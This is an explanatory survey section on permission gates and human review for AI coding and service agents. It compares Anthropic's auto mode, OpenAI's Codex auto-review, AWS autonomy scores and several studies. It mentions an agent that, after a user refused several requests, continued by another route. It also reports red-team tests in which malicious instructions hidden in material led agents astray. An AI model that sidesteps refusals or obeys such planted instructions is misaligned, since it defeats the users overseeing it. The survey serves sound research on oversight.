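These results matter for any gate that sends doubtful cases to a person. The shop's 0.5% limit on the chance of a wrong $2,000 refund holds only if reviewers catch every error. If they caught 13.6% of errors, a $10 review would be worth its cost only when the agent's chance of failure was above about 3.7%.

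Refund reviewers might do much better than this, because the testers were not working on their own code and wrong approvals had no consequences for them. People also seem to pay more attention to some decisions than others, since Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. The study reports no false-alarm rates for the testers or for auto mode.

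Anthropic also studied real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. A language model classified 6.3% of the manual-approval sessions as containing serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work.

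The safety company Apollo Research then tested the classifier with simulated attacks. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across all the attacks, including a set Anthropic never saw. The added context helps because a command that is routine for a private repository can leak code if the repository is public. A similarity measure based only on command text could not distinguish the two cases.

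### OpenAI's reviewer

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a similar gate for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex normally works in a sandbox, an environment that restricts which files and networks it can reach. If it needs to do something outside the sandbox, a separate agent considers the user's intent, the surroundings, the security policy and the likely impact. OpenAI's user documentation, *Auto-review*, lists the kinds of harm the reviewing agent should block, such as searching for passwords or sending them to untrusted sites.

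In an illustrative 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer. The reviewer rejected seven, and Codex found a safer alternative for four of those, so users had to handle only three. In tests, the reviewer denied 90.3% of simulated actions that went too far. It approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests, which OpenAI compared with requests that users had approved. Since users sometimes approve things carelessly, agreeing with them doesn't prove the reviewer was right. The reviewer also doesn't check actions inside the sandbox.

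Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to compare the two products. Trajectory Labs hid malicious instructions in material that the agents read, and ran each of 72 scenarios ten times. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the attacks succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% with Auto-review. None succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against those models without a gate, so the Claude result is mostly due to the models rather than the gate.

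Google and Microsoft also offer coding agents, but the surveys do not report comparable error rates for their gates.

### A score from the last 50 actions

AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* presents a design that does use the agent's record, scoring each agent out of 100 based on its last 50 actions. Accuracy makes up 25% of the score; safety, consistency and compliance 20% each; and efficiency 15%. A new agent can only read and list data. As its score rises, it gains permission to write data, then to carry out most actions, and finally gets full access, with its actions checked only afterwards.

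An agent needs a score of 96 throughout the 50 actions to reach the top level, and loses that level if the score falls to about 91. If its other four scores are perfect, it can reach the top level with 84% accuracy and keep full access until accuracy falls to about 64%. The design has a separate minimum for safety but not for accuracy.

Even 50 perfect actions would show only that the agent's success rate is above 94%, by the clean-record formula. Like AGENTCAP's score, this score combines all kinds of work. If an agent does ten order look-ups for every refund, its last 50 actions include only four or five refunds.

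One of the design's checks compares the agent's current use of a tool with its usual pattern. The laptop refund would probably pass this simple test of familiarity because it uses the same order and payment tools as any other refund. AWS reports no results from using the design.

### A coding agent that learns when to ask

*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes the research prototype closest to a similarity gate, a coding agent designed to learn from its user's decisions. For each action the agent proposes, a statistical model computes a score from 13 features, including the size of the change, whether it affects security, past test failures, and how often the user has approved or refused similar actions. In the demonstration, actions scoring above 0.90 go ahead silently, those between 0.20 and 0.90 go ahead but appear in a summary, and those below 0.20 need approval.

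In Hedwig, similarity depends largely on which part of the code an action affects and what type of change it makes. Five approvals for one file make Hedwig less likely to request approval for that file again. Its model also uses test failures, which provide some evidence of whether past work succeeded, beyond the developer's approval.

Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on 11 file changes, using decisions from two imaginary developers, one cautious and one permissive. A language model judged that the cautious developer would want to review four of the changes. Hedwig requested reviews of those four and two others. Claude Code, given the same preferences as written instructions, requested reviews of only two changes, both among the four. The permissive developer needed no reviews. Hedwig requested four, and Claude Code requested none.

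This was a single run with no real developers, and Hedwig had already trained on 60 decisions (20 examples, each used three times). By the paper's definition of the weights, training on the cautious developer's refusals made Hedwig more likely to approve risky changes, so either the definition is reversed or the model learned the opposite of what it should have.

### Predicting what a user would allow

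*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* surveyed 205 people on which data an imaginary assistant could share in situations such as booking a flight or filing taxes. It then presents a permission assistant that predicts a person's answers from their earlier answers and those of similar people.

| Earlier queries answered by the user | Accuracy | Share of unwanted requests allowed |
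|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 30.6% |
| 1–4 | 77.7% | 25.4% |
| 4–16 | 85.1% | 15.2% |

Users allowed 69% of the requests in the data, so a rule that allows every request would be 69% accurate. With no history, the assistant was slightly less accurate than that, but a few past answers improved its accuracy a lot. On the 25.9% of requests where it was most confident, the assistant was 94.4% accurate. A real system could decide only those requests and leave the rest to the user, but it would then automate only about a quarter of decisions.

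The test was easier than real use in one respect. It included only requests that participants said they would always or never allow, and left out those they wanted the assistant to ask about again.

Past decisions predicted new ones poorly for people whose preferences varied by topic. One participant was generally willing to share data about travel, health and home devices, but not about finance, shopping or social life. The assistant predicted this person's answers with only 49% accuracy, apparently because it applied what it had learned from one group of topics to the other.

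The participants' answers could also be wrong. When they mistakenly thought a task needed a piece of data, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time, and an assistant that learned from those answers would do the same.

### Rules that users write in advance

Users can also decide in advance what an agent may do. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided on every action. A second group decided only on those a language model referred to them. A third group began by setting a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private data.

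| Method | Unrequested actions blocked | Unrequested actions approved when asked | Approval requests per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 59.6% | 40.3% | 18.0 |
| Model refers some actions | 53.9% | 46.1% | 10.0 |
| Rules written in advance | 39.6% | 66.8% | 10.9 |

People who set their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them, and they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, only 15 were allowed automatically. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference from the group that approved every action was statistically significant, but the difference from the model-review group was not.

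The middle row again shows how much a gate depends on its reviewers. The language model referred all seven unrequested actions to a person, but people still approved nearly half of them. Not all of these actions were harmful. One was a phone call to the airport to check a flight, which most participants in every group approved.

Applying such rules requires software to work out what each of an agent's tools does. In a test on 120 tools, a language model that read the tools' descriptions identified the main type of action correctly for 90.0% of them. Keyword matching was right for 78.3%, and copying the label of the tool with the nearest embedding was right for 45.8%. A tool that reads emails and one that deletes them may have descriptions that differ by only a few words, but their consequences are very different.

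Yan also describes Janus, a system whose permission assistant turns a single decision into a general rule. In tests with simulated users, a rule suited to one case did not always fit a later one. Michael and Roesner (2026) raise a similar concern in *How Agents Ask for Permission*. Two of the 21 proposals they reviewed learn from users' choices but don't let users prevent or reverse the updates, as if a decision made once would be right in all future circumstances.

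### How software practitioners decide

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others about how they respond to permission requests. Nearly all (98%) were more willing to grant read-only access, and 82% were more willing when the agent worked in an isolated environment. Two-thirds were less willing if a request did not fit the task. More than half (57%) were more willing if they trusted the tool or its maker from experience or reputation, and 32% supervised an agent less closely after it had worked reliably several times.

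Practitioners therefore use an informal reliability record, but they also pay less attention to requests that seem familiar. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, then noticed the agent was "asking for similar permissions. So after that, I stopped caring." A third of those surveyed said they had become less careful over time, and a fifth approved requests by default.

Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or time pressure rather than a preference, so a gate that learns from them has the same weakness as a competence-aware system whose reviewer approves everything. Refusals can be ambiguous too. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and continued by another route, and the interviewee could not tell whether that route respected the refusals. To learn from a refusal, a gate would need information on whether the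 person objected to one command or to the whole approach.

### What a direct test would need

All the learning systems above predict what people will approve, though Hedwig also considers test failures. To test similarity gating directly, researchers would have to check whether it stops more of an agent's failures than other gates that send the same number of tasks to people. They would need a log of tasks with their full context, the checked outcome of each task, and each gate's decision based only on earlier tasks. They would also need to know how the agent would have done on the tasks the gate refused.

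The rate at which the agent would have failed on refused requests is usually missing. Suppose a gate refuses 400 of 1,000 refund requests, and 1% of those it allows go wrong. If the agent would also have failed on 1% of the refused requests, the gate is no better than chance, and 396 of its escalations are needless. If the agent would have failed on 40% of them, the gate has prevented 160 errors. When a person takes over every refused request, the shop's records look the same in both cases.

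To tell the two cases apart, the shop can log the agent's proposed refunds, as long as the person decides without seeing them. For tasks with many steps, the agent could work in a simulated copy of the shop's systems. A random sample of refused tasks would be enough. If the agent gets 24 of 40 sampled tasks right, the shop can estimate that about 240 of the 400 escalations were needless, with a plausible range of roughly 180 to 295.

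The agent should stay the same throughout the test, and some of the tasks should be of unfamiliar kinds that are absent from its record. The test should compare the similarity gate with random selection, separate records for each category, and a classifier that judges harm and consent, as auto mode does. It needs enough tasks on which two gates disagree, since only those help show which gate is better. It should also count the cost of each failure, since one wrong $2,000 refund matters more than several wrong $20 ones.

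Researchers could start by replaying a similarity gate on existing data. Simulated customer-service benchmarks and the datasets used to test routers already record results for every task, including those a gate would have refused. This would put no customer's money at risk. It would not show how carefully people review escalated tasks, but researchers could measure that separately by planting errors, as in Anthropic's August study.
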